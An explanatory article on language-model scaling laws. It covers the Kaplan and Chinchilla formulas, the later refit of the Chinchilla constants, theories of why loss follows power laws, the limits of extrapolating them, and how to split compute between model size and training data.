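# Scaling Laws and Scarce Training Data: Do the Predictions Show Diminishing Returns?

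## What is a scaling law, and what would diminishing returns mean?

A scaling law, in machine learning, is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers derive one by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, measuring how well each performs, and fitting a curve to the results. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the best-established laws describe pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers use them to decide how large the next model should be and how much text to train it on. The same formulas imply that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. People disagree about whether that is a problem and whether a shortage of human-written text will make it worse, and they often mean different things by "diminishing returns".

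### What a model learns, and how researchers score it

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are units of text that average about 0.8 of an English word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. The number of parameters (N) is the model's size.

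The score is the loss, the average error on text the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared at position i. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Lower is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because most sentences can continue in several sensible ways. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is the irreducible loss (E). The rest is the reducible loss, which larger models and more data can lower.

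Training tokens (D) are all the tokens the model processes, including repeats, while unique tokens (U) exclude repeats. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. It is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate the correction. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through 23 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

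The blog essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives a practitioner's account of what a model learns during training, and says that much of this account is tacit knowledge. The model first learns common correlations, then rarer and more complicated ones. The essay compares this to a telescope, with model size as the aperture and the amount of data as the exposure time. More of either reveals fainter detail. If this is roughly right, we should expect diminishing returns, because learning a pattern that matters in one sentence out of a million can reduce the average error only slightly.

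### Reading a power law

Most scaling laws are power laws: multiply the input by a fixed factor, and the output always changes by another fixed factor. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Starting from a loss of 6:

| Compute (relative) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | |
| 10 | 5.35 | 0.65 |
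| 100 | 4.77 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 4.25 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.79 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 3.37 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.01 | 0.37 |

Each step lowers the loss by slightly less than the step before, but takes ten times as much additional compute. The first step takes 9 additional units, while the last takes 900,000 and lowers the loss by a little over half as much as the first.

On a sheet of ordinary graph paper a metre wide, with a million units of compute at the right edge, the curve falls from 6 to 3.4 in the first ten centimetres and by another 0.37 over the remaining ninety. On logarithmic axes, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance, the same numbers make a straight line, because taking logarithms of both sides gives log(loss) = constant − 0.05 × log(C), the equation of a line with slope −0.05.

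The exponent in this example is the one for compute that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which started the field's interest in these formulas. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the straight lines in its graphs misled people. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the graphs have log scales on both axes, with ranges cropped so that each line runs from corner to corner, so a reader can learn nothing from how steep the lines look. The numbers along the axes show that halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. If accuracy means one divided by loss, compute grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling".

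The arithmetic is right, but one divided by loss understates progress when part of the loss, called the floor, can never be removed. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure, and very tentatively guessed that the floor was near 1.7. By that measure, going from 6 to 3 removes about 70% of the reducible loss. On log axes, the reducible loss can follow a straight line while the total loss bends as it nears the floor, so a bend in total loss alone doesn't show that the scaling law has failed.

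### The measurements of 2020

Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion. (They left out of the count the parameters that merely encode vocabulary and word position, which made the trends cleaner.) The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, in amounts from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found three power laws:

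- For model size, the exponent was 0.076, so that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.
- For unique tokens it was 0.095, which makes about 6% per doubling.
- For compute, with the best choice of model size at each budget, it was 0.050, or a little over 3% per doubling.

Each law holds only when the other resources are not the bottleneck. The network's shape had little effect on loss, even when the team varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40.

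The team saw no departure from the straight lines within the range of their experiments, but argued that the lines must eventually level off because language is not fully predictable. They also found that their own formulas contradicted each other at roughly 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than was possible under the data law. Training runs have since used more compute than that; Ord puts GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The contradiction followed from the team's advice to use most new compute for larger models and little for more text, which later work revised.

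Nobody had derived these laws from theory. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of them, which made it hard to know where the laws could be trusted. Later formulas are also curves fitted to data, including the Chinchilla law of 2022, which adds an explicit term for irreducible loss.

### Three claims under one name

Suppose a company spends ten times as much compute on its next model and the result disappoints. Someone who blames diminishing returns might mean any of these:

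- Returns fall along the predicted curve. Each further tenfold of compute buys a smaller drop in loss, as the formula always implied.
- Results fall below the curve. The new model predicts text worse than the formula forecast for its size and data.
- Scarce data changes the curve. Compute keeps growing, new text does not, and the loss flattens sooner than it would with a free supply.

Few people dispute that returns fall along the curve. Kaplan and colleagues concluded this in 2020, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it: each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. The conclusion follows from a fitted exponent and some arithmetic. People can reasonably disagree about whether the gains are worth the extra compute. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an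 exponent of 0.05, an increase of that size lowers the loss by only about a fifth, yet Ord calls both leaps very perceptible.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks that only results worse than the scaling law predicts would be news. He argued this in November 2024, amid press rumours that the newest models were disappointing, in the comments on Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*. In that post, the economist Scott Sumner had argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks will not learn ten times as much from a hundred more, and that language models face the same problem. Gwern replied that the returns "have always diminished", and that researchers had measured by how much and designed their models accordingly. In his view, the rumours mattered only because they suggested trouble "above and beyond the predicted power law". His blog entry *Scaling 'Diminishing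 Returns'* proposes reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than an extrapolation of the known scaling laws.

This seems correct scientifically, but a cost can be ruinous even if everyone in the field foresaw it, and the investors who pay it may not have known about the formulas that predicted it.

Gwern also listed possible explanations for the rumours. Training might have become unstable. The model might have trained normally but learned less than it should. Data-centre limits might have held the run to ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had made much larger jumps. The model might predict text as well as forecast but stop improving on reasoning tests, or it might improve on the tests without impressing users. Only the second explanation, a model that trains normally but predicts text worse than forecast, counts against the scaling law. An unstable run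 would also miss the forecast, but that would be an engineering failure, because the laws describe well-tuned training.

Testing for a shortfall requires a forecast made in advance, and scaling laws are ordinarily used to make such forecasts. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to predict large models' performance from small, cheap experiments before committing to an expensive run. The tester then needs the large model's size, its training tokens and its measured loss on the same kind of unseen text. Precision matters because the curve is so flat. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 with the random starting point alone, and at a loss of 3, that variation corresponds to about a 14% difference in compute.

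The forecast is itself uncertain. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, shows that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the fitted law, so a model might miss one team's curve and match another's. Outsiders can seldom run the test. *First principles on AI scaling*, by the blogger dynomight, notes that developers often do not publish the loss, and that they train on different datasets, which makes their losses hard to compare. Press reports about a disappointing model are weak evidence for or against this claim.

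Before the debate about scarce data began, Kaplan and colleagues reported that returns diminish if either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows. By their data law, no model trained on 23 billion tokens of text would get below a loss of about 2.1, whatever its size. Dynomight ran a similar calculation with the Chinchilla law and concluded that no model trained on GPT-3's dataset could match PaLM, a later Google model with more training text, however much compute it used.

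So when loss flattens because text is scarce, that may be exactly what a formula with both N and D predicts. It is easy to mistake for a shortfall, though, if loss is plotted against compute alone and compared with a curve that assumed plentiful text. The new model will have a higher loss than that curve predicts, even if the fuller formula fits it perfectly. Telling the two apart requires runs at the same compute, some with fresh text and some without.

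Kaplan and colleagues made a small start on this by training models on fixed subsets of their data and ending each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. With a small subset, making the model larger soon stopped helping. But they did not tune their safeguards against overfitting (learning the training text so closely that loss on unseen text rises), and they warned that better safeguards could change the results. Such experiments show how a data shortage would affect models, but whether there is a shortage depends on how much usable text exists.

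### The law, the spending and the value

Ord instead separates three things: the scaling law itself, which relates resources to loss on text like the training text; the yearly growth in the compute that leading developers put into pretraining; and the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute. In early 2026 he thought the law might well be holding without any deviation. He believed the growth in compute had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase had become less valuable, possibly because developers had already used all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add.

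Slower growth in compute is not a diminishing return in any of the senses above, but it would look like one from outside. With an exponent of 0.05, slowing compute growth from tenfold to threefold a year cuts the yearly fall in loss from 11% to 5%, even though the scaling curve is unchanged. Records of how much compute each model used would distinguish the two. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord wrote in October 2025 that the scaling-up of pretraining had "stalled out" and that developers had turned to other uses of compute. In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, he expected only a little slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one in 2027 or later.

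Practical value is harder to assess, because loss does not measure it. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* points out that even where the loss follows its trend, it is unclear how this affects what a model does. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* offers one reason why value might lag. A model trained on general web text gets better at forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it gets better at research mathematics, so at large scale a lower loss may bring little of what people want. Ord also allows for the opposite, that revenue could rise faster than any technical score. Each tenfold increase in compute might then earn more than the one before, even while the loss flattened as predicted. Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring how abilities or earnings change with compute.

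## How is loss predicted from model size and training tokens?

To forecast a model's loss, developers need a formula that takes in both its size and its training tokens, because either can hold the model back. The most widely used is the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), a team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and it takes its name from a model of 70 billion parameters that they trained to test their conclusions:

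loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Besides the parameters N and the training tokens D, the formula has five constants, which researchers estimate from experiments.

### What the terms mean

The formula starts by splitting a trained network's loss into three parts that sum to it exactly. The first is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second is the gap between that loss and the loss of the best possible network with N parameters. The third is the gap between the best network's loss and that of the network produced by training on D tokens.

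- E is the irreducible loss, which should equal the entropy (the inherent unpredictability) of natural text.
- A/N^α, the size term, is what the model loses by having only N parameters, even with perfect training.
- B/D^β, the data term, is what it loses because training stops after D tokens.

The identity always holds, but the power laws are assumptions, and so is the idea that the data term depends only on D. A large network might well learn more or less from a given text than a small one does. Hoffmann and colleagues ruled this out on theoretical grounds, because how fast training converges should not depend on the number of parameters.

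The law also assumes that no training text is repeated. In the experiments used to fit it, models trained on fewer tokens than the dataset contained, so D was the number of unique tokens as well as the number of training tokens.

### Fitting the constants

The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million parameters to more than 16 billion, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss. They then looked for the five constants that brought the losses predicted from model size and token count closest to the measured losses.

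To measure closeness, they compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so that a 1% miss counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. They scored each miss with the Huber loss, which squares small misses but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. This keeps a few outlier runs from dominating the fit. They set the boundary between small and large misses at 0.001, or about a tenth of a percent. With a higher boundary, the fit followed the low-compute runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly.

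The team fitted the constants with L-BFGS, an algorithm that starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the total error. This search can settle on values that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so the team ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses and kept the best result, which was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

### The replication

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce these numbers. The authors, from the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph in the DeepMind paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They obtained 245 runs and set aside five with strangely high losses. Fitting the same formula to the other 240 gave different constants:

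| Constant | Original, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The published constants fitted the recovered data badly, mostly because of rounding. The DeepMind paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source files had 0.2849. Because β is the exponent on the number of training tokens, this rounding inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

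Even the unrounded constants fit the data significantly worse than the refitted ones. The team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and with the settings they used, this made the search stop before it reached the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

The same fault made the confidence intervals implausibly narrow, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. The DeepMind team had estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to random subsets of the runs. Each refit also stopped early, close to its starting point, so the estimates hardly varied. For one exponent derived from α and β, the paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably made fewer than 500.

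The refit changed E and β by a statistically significant amount, but not A and α. Halving the data term takes under 7 times as much text with the refit, compared with about 11 times with the original constants. But there is also less to gain from more text, because the refit moves part of the loss out of the data term and into E, which more text cannot reduce.

Chinchilla itself makes a convenient example, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the refitted constants:

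- Size term: 482 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 482 / 5,915 = 0.0815
- Data term: 2,085 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 2,085 / 27,700 = 0.0752
- Loss: 1.817 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Irreducible loss makes up 92% of the total. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens, at four times the compute, would lower the loss by only 0.034. The original constants give almost the same size term, 0.085, but a data term of 0.142, nearly twice the refitted one. Anyone using them would have concluded that Chinchilla was much shorter of text than of parameters. (How to divide compute between the two is the next section's subject.)

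*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found another discrepancy in the original paper. The parameter counts reported for 50 models all differed from those that a standard formula gives for networks of those shapes, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. The law's key results held when it was fitted with either set of counts.

### Why a power law?

The fit does not explain why loss should follow a power law. Most proposed explanations assume that text contains a huge number of patterns of steadily decreasing importance, and that a model learns the most important ones first. Suppose learning the nth pattern reduces loss by n^(−p), and a model can learn only the first N. The patterns it misses then add roughly N^(−(p−1)) / (p−1) to the loss, which is a power law in N. With p = 1.35, the exponent would be 0.35, about what the refit gives for α.

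In a version that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, the patterns are separate units of knowledge or skill, and how often each is needed follows Zipf's law. (Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common.) *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) describes a more mathematical version, which treats the network as a linear regression. The nth pattern has a signal strength proportional to n^(−q), and training corrects errors faster where the signal is stronger. After K training steps, the model has learned roughly the first K^(1/q) patterns, so the remaining error falls as K^(−(p−1)/q). The size exponent is p − 1 and the data exponent is (p − 1)/q, and both depend only on how quickly the patterns in the data weaken as n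 increases.

*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves* (Millidge, 2025) takes this to mean that scaling laws are a property of data and not of particular network designs. Any sufficiently expressive network would show a power law on natural text or images, and a better design would change only the coefficients.

If that is right, it should be possible to work out an exponent by studying the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did so for the data exponent in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their argument has three steps:

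1. Tokens that stand close together tell you more about each other than distant ones do. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−c).
2. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can learn only from correlations that stand out above this noise, so it can make use of context reaching back about D^(1/(2c)) tokens.
3. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−g). Putting the reach from step 2 in place of n gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−g/(2c)).

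The data exponent should therefore be g/(2c). More text helps because it lets the model use longer stretches of context. If c were 1, a hundred times as much text would let it use stretches ten times as long.

The paper measured the two decay rates on TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and on a set of Wikipedia articles. It then compared the predicted slopes with the loss curves of small networks of two standard designs, trained on growing portions of each dataset, and they matched closely. This is the best evidence so far that the text sets the data exponent. However, counting how often every long context occurs is not feasible, so the paper estimated g from trained networks, and the prediction is therefore not fully independent of model training. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its reach, and it covers only the case where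 data is the bottleneck. Nobody has shown that it gives the right exponent for the web-scale text that commercial developers use.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) reaches the same kind of conclusion with a different argument. It argues from Zipf's law to Heaps' law, which says that the number of distinct words grows as a power of a text's length. It then moves to Hilberg's hypothesis, a similar power law for the information in ever longer passages, and finally to neural scaling. It leaves the numerical values of the exponents for future work.

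Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, starts from the network's width instead of the data. The width is the length of the list of numbers in which the network represents each token. A language model has to represent many more features than the list has numbers, so the features overlap and interfere, and the part of the loss this causes falls in inverse proportion to the width. If a developer makes a network deeper in proportion to its width, the parameter count grows as the cube of the width, so this loss would fall as N^(−1/3), an exponent that is also very close to the fitted α. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of crowding can produce power laws without any in the data, and that other researchers have found power-law scaling on artificial data with no evident power-law structure.

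So two quite different theories can account for a size exponent of about a third, and the exponent alone doesn't show which is right. The answer matters to developers because, if the text fixes the exponents, better network designs and training methods can shrink A and B but can't change the fraction of the reducible loss that each tenfold increase in resources removes. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, wrote that future models and training approaches should try to raise the exponents. Li and Maddison's results give some support to the idea that the text fixes the data exponent. They fitted their regression-style model to networks trained with two different optimisers, and their constants imply a data exponent of about 0.20 in both cases, although they don't remark on it.

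### How far ahead can the formula see?

A formula can describe existing training runs well and still predict new ones badly. The fair test is to fit it only to runs that used little compute, then check its predictions for runs that used much more.

Li and Maddison tested the Chinchilla law on the recovered DeepMind data. When they fitted it to all the runs with fixed compute budgets, it described them well, including the largest. Its predictions got worse when they withheld the runs that used the most compute from the fit. The largest test run then used fifty times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

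They repeated the test over a wider range with their own models of up to 2 billion parameters. The Chinchilla law stayed accurate until the predicted runs used about 20 times the compute of the runs used for fitting, and its errors grew quickly from about 100 times. At roughly 1,000 times, its average error works out to about 9% of the loss. Their rival formula, the noisy quadratic system, was off by 2% to 3%. It simulates the course of training and has seven or eight adjustable constants, compared with the Chinchilla law's five. The noisy quadratic system predicted the new runs better despite fitting the original runs less closely, so its advantage was not just the closer fit to old data that extra constants can give.

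These models were small by commercial standards, with a tiny vocabulary and short contexts, so the thresholds of 20 and 100 may not carry over. People still routinely use the law across much wider gaps. The largest fixed budget in DeepMind's experiments was 3 × 10²¹ operations. Chinchilla used about 200 times that, and GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 7,000 times. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the line relating compute to the lowest achievable loss curved slightly on logarithmic axes, so projections from their smallest models disagreed with those from larger ones, but they left this for future work.

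Li and colleagues (a different Li) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found no consensus on how far a scaling law can safely be extrapolated. Only 13 of the papers trained models above 2 billion parameters, and most of the 51 did not meaningfully check their law. Li and colleagues also refitted the law many times, changing one choice at a time. Dropping the largest models, or using one learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for every model, changed the recommended model size considerably. The starting guesses for the law's constants mattered too. A search that began from DeepMind's published constants ended almost exactly where it started, which would seem to confirm them, but a full grid search on the same data found a better fit.

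### Do the size and data terms simply add?

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and training tokens. It therefore implies that if a small model and a large one have been trained on the same number of tokens, another billion lowers the loss by the same amount in both. In the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the effect of more tokens depended on model size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) argues that dropping this dependence was a mistake.

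The authors, who work at Meta, examined 404 training runs from an existing collection called Farseer and estimated how the benefit of extra tokens changes with model size. If the terms simply added, it would not change at all. They found that it changed throughout the range, and that larger models mostly gained more from extra text. Their remedy is a single additional exponent, k:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

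With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. With k below 1, extra tokens are worth more to a larger model. They fitted both versions to part of the Farseer collection and part of a smaller collection of their own, then compared the average errors on runs they had held back:

| Held-back runs | Chinchilla law | With k |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more tokens | 1.98% | 0.88% |
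| Farseer, far beyond on both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Own runs, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| Own runs, more tokens | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Own runs, far beyond on both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

At a loss of 2, a 2% error is 0.04, which is more than Chinchilla's loss would fall with four times the compute. The extra exponent clearly helps when only one of the two resources goes beyond the fitted range. The evidence that it helps with the longest forecasts is weaker, because the error on Farseer hardly changed and the large improvement on the authors' own collection is based on three runs.

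The Chinchilla law predicts loss least accurately when model size and data are most out of balance, either because a large model has seen little text or because a small one has seen a great deal. This may explain the high losses in the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded, which had the fewest tokens per parameter in the dataset (under 0.4, compared with 20 for Chinchilla). They were unsure why the losses were so high and noted that the formula fitted badly only on those runs. The poor fit matters for predictions about scarce text because a shortage could leave large models with few tokens per parameter.

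Many developers could not detect the problem from their own runs, because they keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed as they scale up. If the number of tokens D is always 20 times the number of parameters N, and the two exponents are similar, the size and data terms shrink at similar rates, and a fit cannot separate their contributions to the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that adding an interaction between size and data makes the separation harder, because there are then three contributions instead of two. A law fitted to such runs can still predict loss well at the same ratio, but it is unreliable when parameters keep growing and the amount of text does not.

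### What a wrong constant does to a long forecast

E and β are hard to estimate separately. Over a limited range, a lower floor with a slow descent looks much like a higher floor with a faster one. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five unusual runs back in, E rose from 1.82 to 1.89 and β from 0.37 to 0.45. This table works out the loss under all three sets of constants, at 20 tokens per parameter:

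| Compute (operations) | Original constants | Refit | Refit with the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 3 × 10²¹ | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.76 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |

At the compute DeepMind used in its experiments, the three predictions are nearly identical. At a million times that compute, they differ by up to 0.16. Most of the difference comes from E, because an error in E stays the same size at every scale while the other two terms shrink. At 3 × 10²⁷ operations, the refit predicts a total reducible loss of 0.034, hardly more than the standard error of E.

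*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* pointed out two months after the Chinchilla result that leaving out E, the floor on loss, makes an even bigger difference. The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues has no floor, but it behaves much like the Chinchilla law within a certain range. Extrapolated to 3 × 10²⁷ operations, it predicts a loss of about 1.1, which is below the Chinchilla law's floor. The two teams used different text, so their losses are only roughly comparable, but a law without a floor will eventually fall below one with a floor whatever text is used.

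E is also a doubtful measure of the text's entropy, which cannot depend on how a network is trained. When Li and Maddison fitted their own formula to networks trained on the same text with two different optimisers, the irreducible loss was 1.12 for one and 0.45 for the other. In practice, E absorbs whatever the rest of the formula does not explain.

The gap between the original constants and the refit makes it harder to tell whether a very large model has done worse than predicted. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁷ operations and gets a loss of 1.85. That matches the refit's prediction, but under the original constants the developer should have reached the same loss with less than a four-hundredth of the compute.

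## How should a compute budget be split between model size and data?

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a compute budget fixes the product of the two. A developer can use that budget to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss, and it can be calculated from the five constants of the Chinchilla law. The same calculation shows how much more text a developer needs as compute grows.

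### Deriving the split

A developer with a budget of C who chooses N parameters can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this for D leaves N as the only unknown:

loss = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises, so the loss reaches a minimum somewhere in between. There its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D back in place of C/(6N) gives a simpler condition:

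α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens would. The refitted exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the size and data terms should also be nearly equal at that split. For Chinchilla, they are 0.0815 and 0.0752.

Solving for N, and then for D, gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

Here G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If extra text lowers the loss slowly, β is small and the exponent on D is large, because the data term needs much more text to shrink as fast as the size term. With the refitted constants, the exponents are 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens.

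Substituting these values of N and D into the law makes both terms, and therefore the reducible loss, proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The refitted value of αβ/(α+β) is 0.178, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or about 0.66, removing about a third of it. For Chinchilla, that would lower the total loss of 1.97 by about 0.05.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) simplifies the rule further by setting both α and β to exactly one third. Parameters and tokens then each grow as the square root of compute, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), or by 32% for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper finds that these exponents agree well with the Chinchilla runs and the Farseer collection.

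Kaplan and colleagues measured a much smaller exponent in 2020, 0.050 rather than 0.178, partly because their law describes the total loss and has no floor. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, roughly recovered the 2020 exponent from the Chinchilla law by leaving out the floor, using small models and counting parameters as Kaplan's team had.

### Three estimates from one set of experiments

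Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. The first used the training curves of models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens used up to that point. They then fitted power laws to these sizes and token counts as functions of compute.

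For their next estimate, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because loss rises when a model is too small or has seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. Finally, they fitted the Chinchilla law and derived the split from its constants, as above.

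| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted law, original constants | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Fitted law, refitted constants | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The refit removes most of the disagreement between the three methods. A difference of 0.04 in an exponent can change the best model size substantially. At the compute DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, the original fitted law gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, while the training curves gave 67 billion. The refitted constants give 72 billion.

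The valley method is also flawed, because it fits a symmetrical parabola to a valley that is lopsided when α and β differ. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that parabolas give biased answers even on artificial data with no noise, particularly when the tested sizes span a wide range or are not centred on the best one. They applied their analysis to the published experiments for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, and estimated that the bias made the flagship model slightly too small, which wasted 6.5% of its training compute, worth about $1.4 million. This error is small compared with the one DeepMind had set out to correct.

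### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's analysis implied that a model a quarter of that size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better for the same compute (about 5.8 × 10²³ operations). The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run.

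The refitted law puts the two losses only about 0.03 apart. But loss falls so slowly as compute grows that the same law implies a well-divided budget could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the tokeniser and the mix of text, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of model size and data. They warned that four times as much training text is more likely to include the test passages, so they put more weight on the question-answering results. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

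### Why the advice of 2020 was different

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Three such steps would make the model 166 times as large and the text less than six times as long, whereas equal scaling would multiply each by 32. Developers largely followed the advice. GPT-3, Gopher and two other large models of the period ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but all were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

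Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 results to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. The 2020 team used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, before the rate had fallen much. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had over 500 million.

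Two groups tested these explanations in 2024. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the method one step at a time, using over 900 training runs of models with up to 901 million parameters. On one set of web text, the exponent for model size moved like this:

| Method | Exponent for parameters |
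|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

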